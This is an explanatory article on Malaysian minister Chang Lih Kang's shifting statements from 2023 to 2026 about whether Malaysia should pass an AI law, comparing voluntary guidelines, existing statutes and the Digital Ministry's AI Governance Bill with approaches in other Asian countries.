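# Chang Lih Kang on whether Malaysia should pass an AI law

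## Chang's office and the rules Malaysia already had

Chang Lih Kang has been Malaysia's Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation since 3 December 2022. In that post he has spoken several times about whether Malaysia should pass a law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI). His ministry, MOSTI, wrote the country's voluntary AI guidelines. A different ministry, the Ministry of Digital under Gobind Singh Deo, later drafted an AI Governance Bill and opened it to public consultation in July 2026.

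Chang trained as a civil engineer and later earned a master's degree in public administration at the National University of Singapore. He sat in the Perak state assembly from 2008 to 2018, and since May 2018 he has represented Tanjong Malim, also in Perak, in the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house of Parliament. He is a vice-president of the People's Justice Party, whose president, Anwar Ibrahim, is the prime minister. He was still science minister on 10 November 2026, when Xinhua published *Malaysia prioritizes high-skill workforce as it eyes high-tech sector, says official* (2026). That day he opened a training centre for the engineering company Schneider Electric and, according to Astro Awani's *Tenaga kerja berkemahiran tinggi kunci transformasi digital Malaysia* (2026), warned that Malaysian workers could fall behind the technology unless they got practical training. MOSTI routinely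 handles skills and investment and also oversees the country's space and nuclear agencies, while other ministries are responsible for policing the internet and protecting personal data.

### Which ministry does what

When Chang took office, a single ministry under Fahmi Fadzil handled both communications and digital affairs. Anwar announced on 12 December 2023, during a cabinet reshuffle, that it would be split. According to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia establishes digital ministry*, he said AI was among the challenges the government had to manage well. Fahmi kept communications, and Gobind, who had run the communications and multimedia ministry between 2018 and 2020, became digital minister.

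It took some weeks to settle what that half contained. Gobind himself admitted that the coverage of his portfolio was not yet entirely clear to him, as RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted a week after the reshuffle. Fahmi named the first transfers in Business Today's *MDEC, MyNIC and PDPA under Gobind's Digital Ministry* (2023): the agency that promotes the digital economy, the registry for .my internet addresses, and the personal data protection agency. In January 2024 the Cabinet added CyberSecurity Malaysia, the 5G network company Digital Nasional Berhad and the government's administrative modernisation unit, according to The Edge's *DNB, CyberSecurity Malaysia to be placed under Digital Ministry, says Fahmi*. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, which regulates telecoms and online content, stayed with Fahmi. (The International Science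 Council (2025) dates the new ministry to 2024, a few weeks too late.)

The king, the Yang di-Pertuan Agong, formally sets out what each ministry does in an order under the Ministerial Functions Act 1969. He can amend that order, so responsibility for a law can move between ministries without a new Act. The Government of Malaysia's *Perintah Menteri-Menteri Kerajaan Persekutuan (Pindaan) (No. 2) 2025* (2025), one of these amendments, removed a statute on electronic government from the list for the Prime Minister's Department.

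AI ethics stayed with MOSTI, most likely because MOSTI had started first. It launched a National AI Roadmap for 2021 to 2025 in August 2022, four months before Chang arrived and sixteen months before Anwar created the Digital Ministry. The roadmap already contained the seven principles behind the guidelines, so Chang inherited them. MOSTI was probably well into drafting the guidelines by the time Gobind had a ministry, since it had at one point expected to publish them in March 2024. Scoop.my's *AI guidelines will be set to ensure safe use, development* (2024) reports that when the MP Young Syefura Othman brought a motion on regulating AI in July 2024, Gobind replied that MOSTI was developing the guidelines.

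Judging by the portfolios, the legal work fell to Gobind for other reasons. His ministry held data protection and much of cyber security. It also had recent experience in making law. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Gobind Singh Deo*, credits it with the Cyber Security Act 2024, a data-sharing bill and amendments to the data protection statute. The ministry also set up the National AI Office (NAIO), which later developed the AI Governance Bill. According to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia prepares legal framework for AI governance, says Gobind* (2025), NAIO was reviewing a report in June 2025 on whether Malaysia needed new laws or could rely on standards for particular sectors. MOSTI kept charge of the guidelines.

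The Digital Ministry writes guidelines as well as laws, so its work overlaps with MOSTI's. In February 2025 it launched a 158-page set of guidelines for government agencies, which Bernama covered in *Digital Ministry Launches Public Sector AI Adaptation Guidelines* (2025). The official summary, JDN's *Guidelines for the Adoption of AI in the Public Sector*, describes compliance with seven ethical principles as mandatory, which is firmer language than MOSTI used for the country as a whole. The National AI Office's *Practical Guide* turns MOSTI's seven principles into recommendations for public and private organisations.

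### What the guidelines ask, and of whom

Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, or AIGE, on 20 September 2024. MOSTI had prepared them with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, a public university, and many contributors, including the Attorney General's Chambers, the Ministry of Digital, Microsoft, Salesforce and a federation of consumer associations.

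MOSTI's *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* sets out seven principles: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency about how a system works; accountability for its results; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness.

Inclusiveness concerns who benefits from AI. MOSTI's example is the rice farmers of Kedah, who may have little interest in AI itself but could use it to choose seed for their soil. Transparency applies mainly where AI plays a part in a decision. The people behind the system should disclose that they are using AI, what it is for, what data they trained it on and how they maintain it. Anyone affected should be able to challenge the outcome. The seventh principle is vaguer than the others, but it covers human oversight, including a person's power to intervene in every decision the system makes.

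The guidelines address three audiences, which MOSTI (2024) described in its launch statement. The first is the public, for whom the guidelines aim to explain people's rights and responsibilities when they use AI. This part lists what consumers "must" have, including an explanation, a human to deal with instead of a machine, and compensation for damage. The list is worded like a statute, but consumers cannot sue under it. The second audience is policymakers, which MOSTI says include companies that set rules for their own supply chains, such as the national oil company PETRONAS. The third is developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers. One organisation can belong to more than one group.

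Fairness, for example, would matter to a firm building software that reads job applications and picks candidates for interview. Under the part for developers, the firm should consider diverse perspectives at the design stage and take steps against bias in its data and algorithms. Under a sample code of ethics in an appendix, which covers this case, it should check whether the training data could lead the tool to discriminate by gender, age, race, religion or another legally protected characteristic. Another appendix describes a way to measure the result, demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates between groups. If the software put forward 40 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, the gap would be 20 percentage points, and the firm would have reason to recheck its data. MOSTI does not set a maximum acceptable gap.

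If the firm does none of this, it faces no penalty under the AIGE. MOSTI says several times that the guidelines are voluntary, and they contain no fines or complaints procedure. MOSTI suggests an independent advisory agency that could monitor AI and intervene where necessary, but says the idea still needs a feasibility study. A rejected applicant would have to look for a claim under some other law. MOSTI lists several laws next to fairness, including the Employment Act 1955 and the Industrial Relations Act 1967, but doesn't explain how either of these would apply to screening software.

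The principles could bind a firm without any new law if they were written into its contracts. MOSTI encourages suppliers to negotiate terms on responsible AI into their contracts. A supplier that signed such a term and then ignored it would be in breach, and its client could take legal action. This helps business customers but does little for the job applicant, who has no contract with the supplier.

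The text is also rough for a national standard. MOSTI writes that it has yet to develop operational definitions of the seven principles, and their meanings shift between the parts written for different audiences. A few passages read like reviewers' comments left in from a draft, including a request to clarify how additional values fit with the seven principles and a proposal for a single, clear explanation of each. A court can't fine a company for unfairness until somebody has defined it, so anyone turning the AIGE into law would have to do much of the defining afresh.

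MOSTI called the AIGE guidelines a living document and invited each industry to write its own version. It also wrote that current statutes would govern AI "while waiting for the Federal Government to develop a specific AI law" or amend existing laws.

### Laws that already apply

Malaysia had no AI statute when the AIGE came out, but existing laws still applied to offences committed with the help of AI. MOSTI lists about twenty existing laws that it considers relevant, a list broad enough to include the Adoption Act 1952.

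The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 can apply to someone who sends obscene, false or menacing material over a network to threaten or harass another person, whether the material is a real photograph or an AI-generated one. The Penal Code, which is missing from MOSTI's list, covers general crimes such as cheating, criminal intimidation and defamation, so a fraudster who clones a relative's voice to get money can face the same charge as one who forges a letter. The Personal Data Protection Act 2010 governs how businesses handle personal data in commercial transactions, and it can apply to a company that feeds customers' records into an AI system without their consent.

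The first two laws mostly apply after someone has done harm. The third imposes duties in advance, but they cover the data, not the AI system. None of them requires a developer to test a model for bias before selling it. Those who want an AI law now and those who would wait disagree mainly about whether these three laws are enough.

Chang's ministry enforces none of the three. The communications regulator answers to Fahmi's ministry and the data protection agency to Gobind's, while Penal Code cases go to the police and public prosecutors. According to Twentytwo13's *New AI governance and ethics guidelines necessary to build cyber trust*, it was Gobind who spoke at the AIGE launch about how the guidelines would strengthen existing laws such as the Cyber Security Act.

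### From an idea to an Act

Malaysian ministers speak of "considering", "drafting" and "tabling" a law, and news reports sometimes blur the three.

In June 2025, Malaysia was considering an AI law but had not committed to one. Gobind said that the Cabinet would decide the next steps after it had evaluated NAIO's study. A law would next have to be drafted, which means that the responsible ministry works out the policy and, with the Attorney General's Chambers, puts it into legal language. The ministry may ask for public comments on its proposals during this stage, and the text can still change a good deal afterwards or be dropped. The Cabinet then has to approve the bill before a minister takes it to Parliament.

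Tabling the bill means formally introducing it in Parliament, normally in the Dewan Rakyat. The minister presents the bill without a debate at the first reading. Members debate its purpose at the second reading, go through the clauses in committee, and vote on the final text at the third reading. The bill then goes through similar stages in the Dewan Negara, the upper house, which can delay an ordinary bill but cannot block it permanently.

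After both houses pass the bill, it goes to the Yang di-Pertuan Agong for royal assent. If he does not sign it within 30 days, it becomes law anyway. The government must then publish the Act in the official Gazette, but the Act may not take effect immediately, because many Acts let the minister set the starting date. The Cyber Security Act, for instance, appeared in the Gazette on 26 June 2024 and took effect on 26 August.

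## What Chang said about an AI law, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, less than eight months into the job, Chang raised the idea of an AI law in an interview with The Star, an English-language daily. MOSTI released its guidelines more than a year later.

### The bill he raised in July 2023

The Star's *Law on AI being studied* (23 July 2023) reported that MOSTI was looking into regulating AI applications and considering "spearheading the drafting of a Bill". Chang said the ministry would consult technology experts, lawyers, other interested groups and the public.

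His most specific proposal was that anything AI had produced, "entirely or in part", should be clearly labelled, for example as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". Taken literally, this would require a shopkeeper to label an advertisement if a chatbot had tidied two of its sentences. He also wanted Malaysia to adopt global standards for AI transparency and to push for certification alongside them. The standards might cover how to label content and how to explain an AI system in plain terms.

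The Malaysian Insight's *Govt mulling laws to regulate AI* (2023), which retold the interview the same day, includes his remarks on elections. Chang thought the risk of AI-made libel and misinformation showed why the country needed clear rules. He said laws could require people to be open about where information came from, and could set "severe penalties" for using AI tools to spread falsehoods. He also wanted the government to push social media companies to find and remove such content, and to teach the public to recognise it.

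Malay Mail published Chang's fullest list of what the Act should contain: transparency, data privacy, accountability and cybersecurity. He said the law could also provide for public education about AI and for research and development.

MOSTI would have needed a law to fine anyone for leaving off a label, but it could have paid for research or a public awareness campaign out of an ordinary budget. At this point Chang had a list of topics, but most of the work of designing a law remained. Neither Malay Mail nor The Malaysian Insight gives a timetable, names a regulator, or explains whether the company that makes an AI tool or the person who publishes its output would have to apply the label.

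The two outlets also disagreed about how far Chang had got with a law. The Malaysian Insight wrote that the ministry was "considering" leading the drafting. Malay Mail wrote that it "is preparing a Bill", and that the law would compel people to label AI-generated material. Both were working from The Star's interview, and The Star also wrote "considering", so Malay Mail probably overstated the progress. Chang's own words on labels were cautious too: "we should actively explore and advocate for policy measures". None of the three outlets mentions a draft text. There is no sign that MOSTI had written a bill, so it would be wrong to say that Chang later withdrew one.

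### A code of ethics first

By October 2023 Chang was describing the work differently. He posted about it on Facebook on 10 October, after an MP asked in the Dewan Rakyat that week how the government monitored the use of AI. According to Bernama's *Mosti Developing Code Of Ethics, Governance For AI* (2023), he wrote that MOSTI was developing a code of ethics and governance, which became the AIGE. He expected the code in 2024 and said it would form the basis of AI regulation in Malaysia. MOSTI was also examining whether Malaysia needed a legal framework and an AI Act.

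This was a weaker commitment than July's. In July Chang was considering whether MOSTI should lead the drafting of a bill, and in October whether Malaysia needed an Act at all. The wording of a Facebook post is weak evidence, but it fits what he said over the following months. He also mentioned a committee, chaired by the government research agency MIMOS, that would draw up national AI standards. He gave a date for the code, but not for the standards or the possible Act.

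On 1 November Chang spoke to reporters after the Asian Human Rights Defenders Forum, a regional meeting of activists. The Vibes' *AI* (2023) reported that the government planned a framework to protect human rights where AI was involved and to hold violators accountable. Chang said a comprehensive code of ethics and governance was imperative, but the report does not mention a law. A voluntary code carries no penalties, so it does not fit well with the plan to hold violators accountable.

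In The Star's *An eye on AI* (2023), a feature published on 31 December, Chang said that "AI regulations is the end goal" and that the work would start with AI governance and a code of ethics. He was already worried that strict rules would discourage businesses from taking risks. "Regulations" is ambiguous here because in Malaysia it can also mean the detailed rules that a minister makes under an existing Act. The Star took him to mean laws, and his later statements support that reading.

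### What he promised in 2024

In October Chang had called the code the basis of AI regulation, which left open whether anyone would have to obey it. On 7 May 2024, after giving the keynote address at the German-Malaysian Business Forum in Kuala Lumpur, he told reporters that the AIGE was in its final stage and was "not legally binding". He said its purpose was to tell industry users the dos and don'ts of adopting AI, Bernama reported.

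In a statement later that month, he called the AIGE a "starting point" for making responsible AI a settled practice. According to China Daily, he expected it to be followed by ways of measuring whether organisations lived up to the principles, work on how AI ethics fitted with existing laws, and guides for particular sectors. These would inform policymaking, but he did not promise a bill in the statement as China Daily reported it.

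Chang made his firmest commitment to a law on 14 August 2024, in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to boost AI adoption, fill talent gaps, says minister* (2024). Most of the interview was about getting small businesses to use AI and training people to manage it. On the law, he said Malaysia would need "a new piece of legislation for sure, but in the future", and he called the coming guidelines a first step towards regulation. Ten months earlier, his ministry had been examining whether an Act was necessary. He was now sure that it was, but he still gave no date.

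He was more guarded when the government launched the AIGE in Putrajaya on 20 September. Bernama's *AIGE To Serve As Initial Reference For Industries, AI Players* (2024) reported that the guidelines would be an initial reference and not a legal requirement. Chang wanted companies to treat them as "a discipline to adhere to" before the government brought in new laws. He hoped Parliament would eventually legislate certain aspects of them, but warned that this might take time. When a reporter asked why the government hadn't already done so, he replied that existing laws were adequate.

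Chang may not have been retreating, although hoping to legislate parts of the guidelines sounds weaker than needing a new law for sure. "Hope" is Bernama's paraphrase, and Chang's own phrase, "before introducing new laws", presupposes that new laws would come. The change in what he expected Parliament to pass is more interesting. In August he spoke of a new piece of legislation, whereas Parliament could write parts of the AIGE into existing statutes, such as the data protection law, without passing an AI Act. Chang did not say which parts he had in mind.

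At the launch, Chang said he planned more talks with other ministries, including the Digital Ministry, to keep the guidelines relevant. He also announced that the government would set up an AI office that November. The next steps he described did not include drafting an AI law.

Harapan Daily's *Government prefers soft approach in monitoring AI tech* reports a written reply by Chang without a date, so the reply is hard to place in the sequence. The MP S. Kesavan had asked whether Malaysia would table a specific law to stop people using AI for crime. Chang said the government preferred a "soft approach", meaning standards and codes of ethics, to law enforcement. As reported, he neither promised a law nor ruled one out.

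### One press conference in Ipoh

Chang made his most widely reported remarks on an AI law on 3 May 2025, while taking questions from reporters after opening a summit for entrepreneurs at a school in Ipoh, Perak.

Bernama's *No Plans Yet For AI Law, AIGE Currently In Use* (2025) reported that there were no plans yet to draft laws on the misuse of AI. Chang said there was "no clear time frame yet" for a law, but that it was "our eventual goal", so that the AIGE could be enforced as law. Until then, the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code would still apply.

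The Star reporter's account of the same press conference, *Tweaks needed in existing laws to regulate AI, says minister* (2025), led instead with Chang's comment that the two existing laws "might need some amendment here and there" to keep pace with the technology. This was a small change from the previous September, when he had called existing laws adequate. He also said Malaysia was far behind in enacting an AI law and that doing so would take time.

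The Star published a second version the next day, *Urgent need for AI law* (2025). Chang had said that existing laws might need amending, but The Star now reported that they did. The headline went further, though neither article quotes him calling an AI law urgent, and the second still reports him saying that there was no clear timeline. The closest he came was "we need to catch up", which he said while talking about changes to existing statutes. Amending the Penal Code to deal with deepfake fraud, for example, would be a much smaller job than writing a law on AI.

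So a reader in Malaysia could have learned that weekend either that the government had no plans for an AI law or that it urgently needed one, from the same few minutes of questions. The other outlets mostly took Bernama's side:

- Malay Mail's *Science minister says no AI law for now* (2025) ran Bernama's text and added scammers to the headline. The warning about scammers came from an official at the National Anti-Financial Crime Centre, whose earlier remarks Bernama had included as background.
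- Free Malaysia Today's *No plans yet for law on misuse of AI, says minister* (2025) used nearly the same text. Its subheading has Chang saying that the guidelines "are sufficient for now", but he doesn't say so in the article underneath.
- The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025) put the guidelines first and the missing law second. It has Chang calling a law the "ultimate goal" where Bernama has "eventual", perhaps because somebody was translating from Malay. It also dates the launch of the AIGE to 2023, a year too early.
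- Kamel (2025), in *MOSTI*, a piece for the technology site Lowyat.NET, described a law as the long-term objective and credited The Edge as its source.

Of the five outlets that reported "no plans", at least two reprinted or closely followed Bernama, and Kamel also worked from another outlet's story, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than five independent reports would be. The phrase is a paraphrase. No outlet quotes Chang saying that there were no plans to draft a law, and The Star's two articles don't contain the claim. Both Bernama and The Star quote him saying that there was no clear time frame, which is slightly different, since a ministry can plan a law without knowing when it will be ready. Bernama may well have summed him up correctly, but the safest account of what he said that day is that an enforceable law was the eventual goal and that it had no date.

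The reports also differ on what he said about industry. According to Bernama, MOSTI had consulted companies about the AIGE and all of them had agreed to adhere to it. The Star quotes him as saying that they agreed the AIGE "is something that should be enacted". Supporting a law is a bigger commitment than agreeing to follow voluntary guidelines, because a regulator could one day penalise the companies under it. Chang may have said both things. The Star's version is a direct quotation, but it is still his description of what the companies thought, and neither outlet names any of them.

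Bernama and The Star also differ on the goal. Bernama quotes Chang as wanting to make the AIGE enforceable, while The Star quotes him as wanting "a law that can be enforced", which could be a quite different text. Such a law would probably have been easier to draft than an enforceable AIGE, given how loosely MOSTI had worded the AIGE.

### After May 2025

Chang's last known comments on an AI law were at the Ipoh press conference. By July 2025 the Digital Ministry was drafting one, Gobind told Parliament in a written reply reported in The Sun's *Digital Ministry drafting AI bill to combat deepfake videos*.

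That was about two months after the "no plans" headlines, but the two ministers did not necessarily contradict each other. In June the National AI Office was still reviewing whether Malaysia needed new laws, so in early May the government may not yet have decided to draft one. Chang may also have been speaking only for MOSTI.

In 2026 he talked about AI often, mostly about skills. On 14 April he gave a talk at the University of Nottingham Malaysia to mark the launch of National Science Week. According to The Star's *Minister urges mindset shift in tech push* (2026), he said ignorance, lack of confidence and fear of new technology were holding the country back, and told students to master AI instead of fearing it. In early August, again in Ipoh, he said the government had no specific programmes yet to introduce younger children to AI and robotics, according to The Star's *Govt focusing on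 tech skills for those aged 18 to 40* (2026).

He came closest to discussing regulation on 18 August 2026, at an event in Kuala Lumpur for the Malaysia Board of Technologists, a professional body. Bernama's *Malaysia Must Evolve Beyond Adopting AI To Create Global Impact* (2026) quotes him describing MOSTI's vision of a high-tech nation, which he said "agile governance" and "enabling policies" would support. He also asked for care over the energy and water that data centres use. "Agile governance" usually means rules that officials revise quickly as a technology changes, which could describe either voluntary guidelines or an Act that leaves the details to a minister. Chang didn't explain which he meant, and Bernama's report doesn't mention the AI Governance Bill, which had gone out to public consultation the month before.

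Chang had made no known remark on that Bill as of early December 2026, though he may have made one that only the Malay or Chinese-language press reported. Ministers commonly leave a colleague's bill to the colleague, so his silence is not good evidence that he opposes it. Gobind has been the one to speak for the Bill, and in October he expected to table it early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

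Between July 2023 and May 2025, Chang changed his mind about when to legislate and which instrument should come first. At first he considered a bill led by MOSTI. By the end of 2023 he had put a code of ethics ahead of it, and in May 2025, with the guidelines in place, he still had no time frame for a law. His idea of the law's content also seems to have shifted, from labels and penalties for AI-made falsehoods to an enforceable version of the AIGE. He treated legislation as the aim throughout, except in October 2023, when his ministry was still examining whether an Act was needed.

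## The case for guidelines first and the case for a law now

Between October 2023 and May 2025, Chang gave his reasons for putting guidelines first, a few at a time and usually in a sentence or two. News reports of his remarks contain no supporting figures. Together, his reasons still make a respectable argument, and several people who want an AI law accept parts of it.

### The "soft approach"

Chang gave his fullest explanation in his written reply to the MP S. Kesavan. According to Harapan Daily, he argued that how a country should monitor AI depends on the state of its own AI ecosystem. He said Malaysia's was still new, so relying on the "hard approach", meaning law enforcement, would disrupt innovation and hold back start-ups.

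The reply probably dates from mid-2024, but the exact day is unconfirmed. In it, Chang said that MOSTI had developed the AIGE, whereas The Star (2024) reported on 8 March that the guidelines were almost complete. Harapan Daily also linked the reply to a story about two ministries examining AI guidelines. The Digital Ministry gave Parliament an answer along those lines on 24 June, recorded in Parlimen Malaysia's *Jawapan-Jawapan Bagi Pertanyaan-Pertanyaan Jawab Lisan Yang Tidak Dijawab Di Dalam Dewan* (2024).

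The worry about start-ups is strongest where a rule costs a small company as much as a large one. If a law made every developer pay for an outside bias test before selling an AI product, a national bank could afford it. A company of five people would have to pay before finding out whether anyone wanted the product, and might decide to build something else.

That is a good argument against applying such a rule to everyone but a weaker one against having a law, since Parliament could exempt small companies or require the test only for systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Chang was more careful in October 2023, when he said that relying "solely" on law would slow innovation and that standards and legislation complement each other, as Bernama reported. On that view Malaysia would need both, and he still had to explain why the standards should come first.

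A law can also help the companies it regulates. In *Finding the Right Balance*, a commentary for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy research body, Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025) accepted that too much regulation could slow AI adoption. But they argued that clearer intellectual property law could encourage innovation, and that sound rules would give local companies legal certainty and help them sell to countries with stricter rules. A Malaysian firm that exports hiring software to Germany will have to meet the EU's rules whatever Malaysia decides.

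Chang's point about the age of the industry is less convincing. It is a reason to go easy on Malaysian developers, but people in Malaysia can use AI tools from anywhere, and a foreign image generator can do the same harm whether or not Malaysia has its own AI start-ups.

### Rules for an unsettled technology

In May 2025, Chang gave another reason for taking time. Speaking in Ipoh, he said AI was so new that "we are unsure whether some things are right or wrong" and that people needed to explore it together, The Star reported.

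His own ministry's guidelines are loosely worded, which supports his position to some extent. The technology also keeps changing. Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab, a computer scientist, made this point about the government's proposed law in July 2026, according to Universiti Malaya's *Prof. Ainuddin in The Star* (2026). He said modern AI changes through continuous fine-tuning (further training) and through plug-ins from other companies. A system could pass a test in January and behave quite differently by June.

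Still, doubt about some uses of AI is no reason to delay rules on others. Few people would defend selling fake nude pictures of a classmate, so Parliament could ban that now and leave harder matters for later, such as how much bias a hiring tool may show. Tan and Nik Sharifulden describe a broader version of this idea, suggested by people they consulted: a basic framework law, with separate standards and sector rules that officials could update without a lengthy parliamentary process. But companies and voters could not tell from the Act alone what it would require.

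Tengku Mohd Tengku Sembok, a computer scientist at the International Islamic University Malaysia, gave the best defence of Chang's plan to issue guidelines before a law, although he wanted more regulation than Chang did. He told The Star in December 2023 that an AI law would take time because it had to go through Parliament, but that organisations could use a code of ethics immediately to practise and prepare for the law. He wanted that law to cover digital systems in general, whether or not they used AI. He also proposed a Board of Computer Professionals, modelled on the board that oversees engineers, and wanted certified experts to approve AI applications.

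Chang's argument works only if the law follows. He never gave a date for the Act, and companies have little reason to prepare for a law without one.

Chang said in Ipoh that the companies MOSTI had consulted agreed the AIGE should become law in time. This would support his position, but it is hard to reconcile with his worry about innovation, because companies that expected a law to stop them innovating would be unlikely to ask for one. Perhaps MOSTI mainly consulted large companies, which can afford to comply and may not mind if smaller rivals can't. Tan and Nik Sharifulden, whose institute held interviews and a roundtable, found that most people involved in Malaysian AI policy preferred a lighter approach for now. Both accounts could be right if companies want a law eventually but not yet, which is roughly Chang's position.

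### Whether existing laws are enough

About six weeks after the Ipoh press conference, the law minister, Azalina Othman Said, took nearly the opposite view, saying that Malaysia must introduce dedicated AI legislation. According to The Sun, she said that AI works in a fundamentally different way from conventional technologies and that existing legal frameworks cannot govern it. She suggested studying the EU AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and defines who is responsible for what. She had written to Gobind proposing that her legal affairs division and the Digital Ministry start discussing new laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia mulling AI-focused laws, says Azalina* (2025).

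Taken literally, her claim is too strong, since the Penal Code already covers voice-cloning fraud. Her interest in the EU's list of responsibilities suggests she meant something easier to defend, that Malaysian law punishes some harmful uses of AI but puts few duties on the companies that build it.

Sarah Yong, who chaired the Malaysian Bar's cyber and privacy laws committee, took a position between those of the two ministers. In May 2025 she told Free Malaysia Today (*Lawyers urge AI legislation alongside reforms to existing laws*) that a new AI law should provide both criminal and civil remedies, but might not be enough without comprehensive changes to older statutes. She also wanted lawmakers to check whether existing law could already deal with the damage. For now, she thought section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act might be sufficient for AI content that was obscene, false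 or menacing. Yong and Chang both favoured amending existing laws but differed over whether an AI law should come at the same time or later.

Kitson Foong, another lawyer in the same article, wanted an AI Act that would define AI-generated content and require disclosure, including watermarks on artificial images and videos. Chang himself had proposed compulsory labels in July 2023.

### The 16-year-old accused of making fake nude images

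In April 2025 police in Iskandar Puteri, Johor, arrested two teenagers while investigating the sale of AI-generated nude photos. Police suspected one of the teenagers, a 16-year-old boy, of making the images with AI tools and pictures from social media. Free Malaysia Today does not report which offences the police were investigating, but several could apply if the allegation was true.

Besides harassment, section 233 covers providing obscene material over a network for commercial purposes. The Penal Code makes it an offence to sell obscene material or make it for sale. Both provisions can apply to AI-generated pictures.

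The Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 is broader. It covers realistic images as well as photographs, and if anyone pictured was under 18, making a sexually explicit image could be an offence even if the boy never shared it. A court might still have to decide whether a particular nude was explicit enough. Yong also mentioned the Anti-Sexual Harassment Act 2022, which lets victims ask a tribunal for compensation.

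These laws leave two gaps. First, if the person pictured was an adult and the boy kept the image on his own phone without selling or sending it, it is hard to see which of these offences he would have committed. Second, none of the four laws clearly requires the company behind the software to stop its tool from undressing real people. Foong asked whether the developer, the user or the platform should pay when AI content ruins a life. The Online Safety Act has since given large platforms duties over harmful content, from January 2026, but an image generator that someone runs at home is not a platform.

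Parliament could close the gap for adults with a short amendment to the Penal Code, much as Chang suggested in Ipoh. An AI law would add most by imposing duties on developers, which would be harder to fit into a criminal code. Such a law might still not have prevented this case, because Malaysia would struggle to enforce those duties on a foreign developer or on free software that the boy had already downloaded.

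### What other countries had done

Chang mentioned the EU AI Act at least twice. In December 2023, shortly after EU negotiators provisionally agreed on it, he mentioned it when he told The Star that the government was following AI regulation abroad. In May 2025, he said that many parts of the world had no such law "except in the European Union".

In October 2024 Wilson Ugak Kumbong, the deputy digital minister, told the Dewan Rakyat that the EU Act was guiding his ministry as it considered whether Malaysia needed an AI bill, according to Bernama's *Dewan Rakyat News-In-Brief* (2024). Chang is not known to have said that the Act was guiding him.

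Three Asian countries make a useful check on his comparison:

| | December 2023 | May 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Proposals before the National Assembly | AI Basic Act passed but not yet in force | Act in force since January, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | The same, with compulsory labels due in September | Compulsory labels in force |
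| Singapore | Voluntary framework and testing toolkit | Voluntary frameworks, plus a ban on manipulated election content | Voluntary frameworks, sector guidelines and targeted laws |

Chang was right in May 2025 if he meant a broad AI law already in force. But South Korea's National Assembly had passed one the previous December, and China had been regulating AI for years without a comprehensive Act. Since August 2023, China had imposed legal duties on companies offering generative AI to its public, covering their training data and what their systems produced. The Star's December 2023 feature described China as having ethical guidelines and working on regulations, which understated its progress.

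His comparison has since weakened. The South Korean Act requires companies to label generative AI output and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring and healthcare. Vietnam, like Malaysia an emerging economy in South-East Asia, passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It is too soon to tell whether either law has hurt start-ups, particularly in South Korea, where the government has held back on fines.

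Singapore is the best example for Chang's side. In March 2020 its communications ministry, MCI (2020), said AI was "still nascent" and that it had no immediate plans for new laws. Chang later gave almost the same reason for waiting. More than six years on, Singapore still relies mainly on existing laws and guidelines. In a parliamentary answer in July, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said that many AI risks were already covered and that the government would act where existing measures fell short. It gave the example of a law against manipulated images of election candidates. In September MDDI described its transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline. Singapore has kept to this approach as its AI industry has grown, so the real reason to wait may not be that Malaysia's industry is young.

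However, Singapore's guidelines depend on other laws to protect people, and Malaysia lacks some of those laws. MDDI noted that employers using AI would still have to follow the fair hiring rules in Singapore's upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. Malaysia has no comparable Act for job applicants.

### Where the two sides really disagree

Chang and his critics all expected Malaysia to have an AI law eventually, but they disagreed about what would happen in the meantime. There is little evidence from Malaysia to settle that question.

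There is no direct evidence on whether an early law would slow a young industry, because Malaysia has never had an AI Act. The Khazanah institute's interviews show what people preferred, and some interviewees may have had an interest in lighter rules. Gobind shared Chang's worry that a bad law could do damage, but he was more willing to try writing a good one. In November 2025, with his ministry already working on a legal framework, he told the Dewan Rakyat that "we do not want laws that limit innovation", Bernama reported. He planned to sort issues by whether they needed legislation, regulations, standards or no law at all.

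There is also no good evidence on whether companies follow voluntary rules. Chang reported only that companies had promised to adhere to the AIGE, and there appear to be no published figures on how many have kept that promise. MOSTI told Parliament in March 2024 that complying with the guidelines could ensure ethical and safe use of AI, but it gave itself no power to check who was complying.

Tan and Nik Sharifulden identified this weakness in March 2025, two months before the Ipoh press conference. They argued that oversight would probably depend on legal duties to report, or to disclose how algorithms work. Without such duties, a government that wants to learn from its guidelines before legislating has to rely on whatever companies choose to tell it. The AI Governance Bill would introduce a way to report AI incidents, which Gobind said would help the government spot patterns of risk, according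 to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Tan and Nik Sharifulden still recommended a softer approach for now and thought tighter rules might follow later.

There is more evidence on whether old laws cover new harms, and most of it suggests that they needed changes, as Chang had conceded in Ipoh. Lim (2026), in *Implications of AI on Cybercrime and the Legal Gaps*, argued that Malaysian law was neither specific nor broad enough to deal with deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages. In June 2026 Gobind told Parliament that the country needed to strengthen its handling of sexual offences against children involving AI (Malay Mail, 2026). By 21 July both houses had passed a Cybercrimes Bill to replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997 (Universiti Malaya, *Prof. Ainuddin in South China Morning Post*, 2026). Foong had asked for changes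 to that Act.

Chang said Malaysia should update old statutes while it waited for an AI law. Gobind wanted to update them and pass an AI law at the same time. He told the Dewan Rakyat in June 2026 that existing laws and the AI Governance Bill would complement each other, with the aim of addressing risks such as deepfakes early, Bernama reported.

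## The AI Governance Bill compared with what Chang proposed

When Chang considered leading the drafting of a bill in July 2023, Malaysia had no separate digital ministry. Two years later, Gobind's digital ministry had the job, apparently without a formal handover. Around June 2025 Gobind asked NAIO for recommendations on AI law and said he would then take a paper to the Cabinet, according to The Sun Malaysia's *NAIO to submit AI law proposal to Gobind by month-end*.

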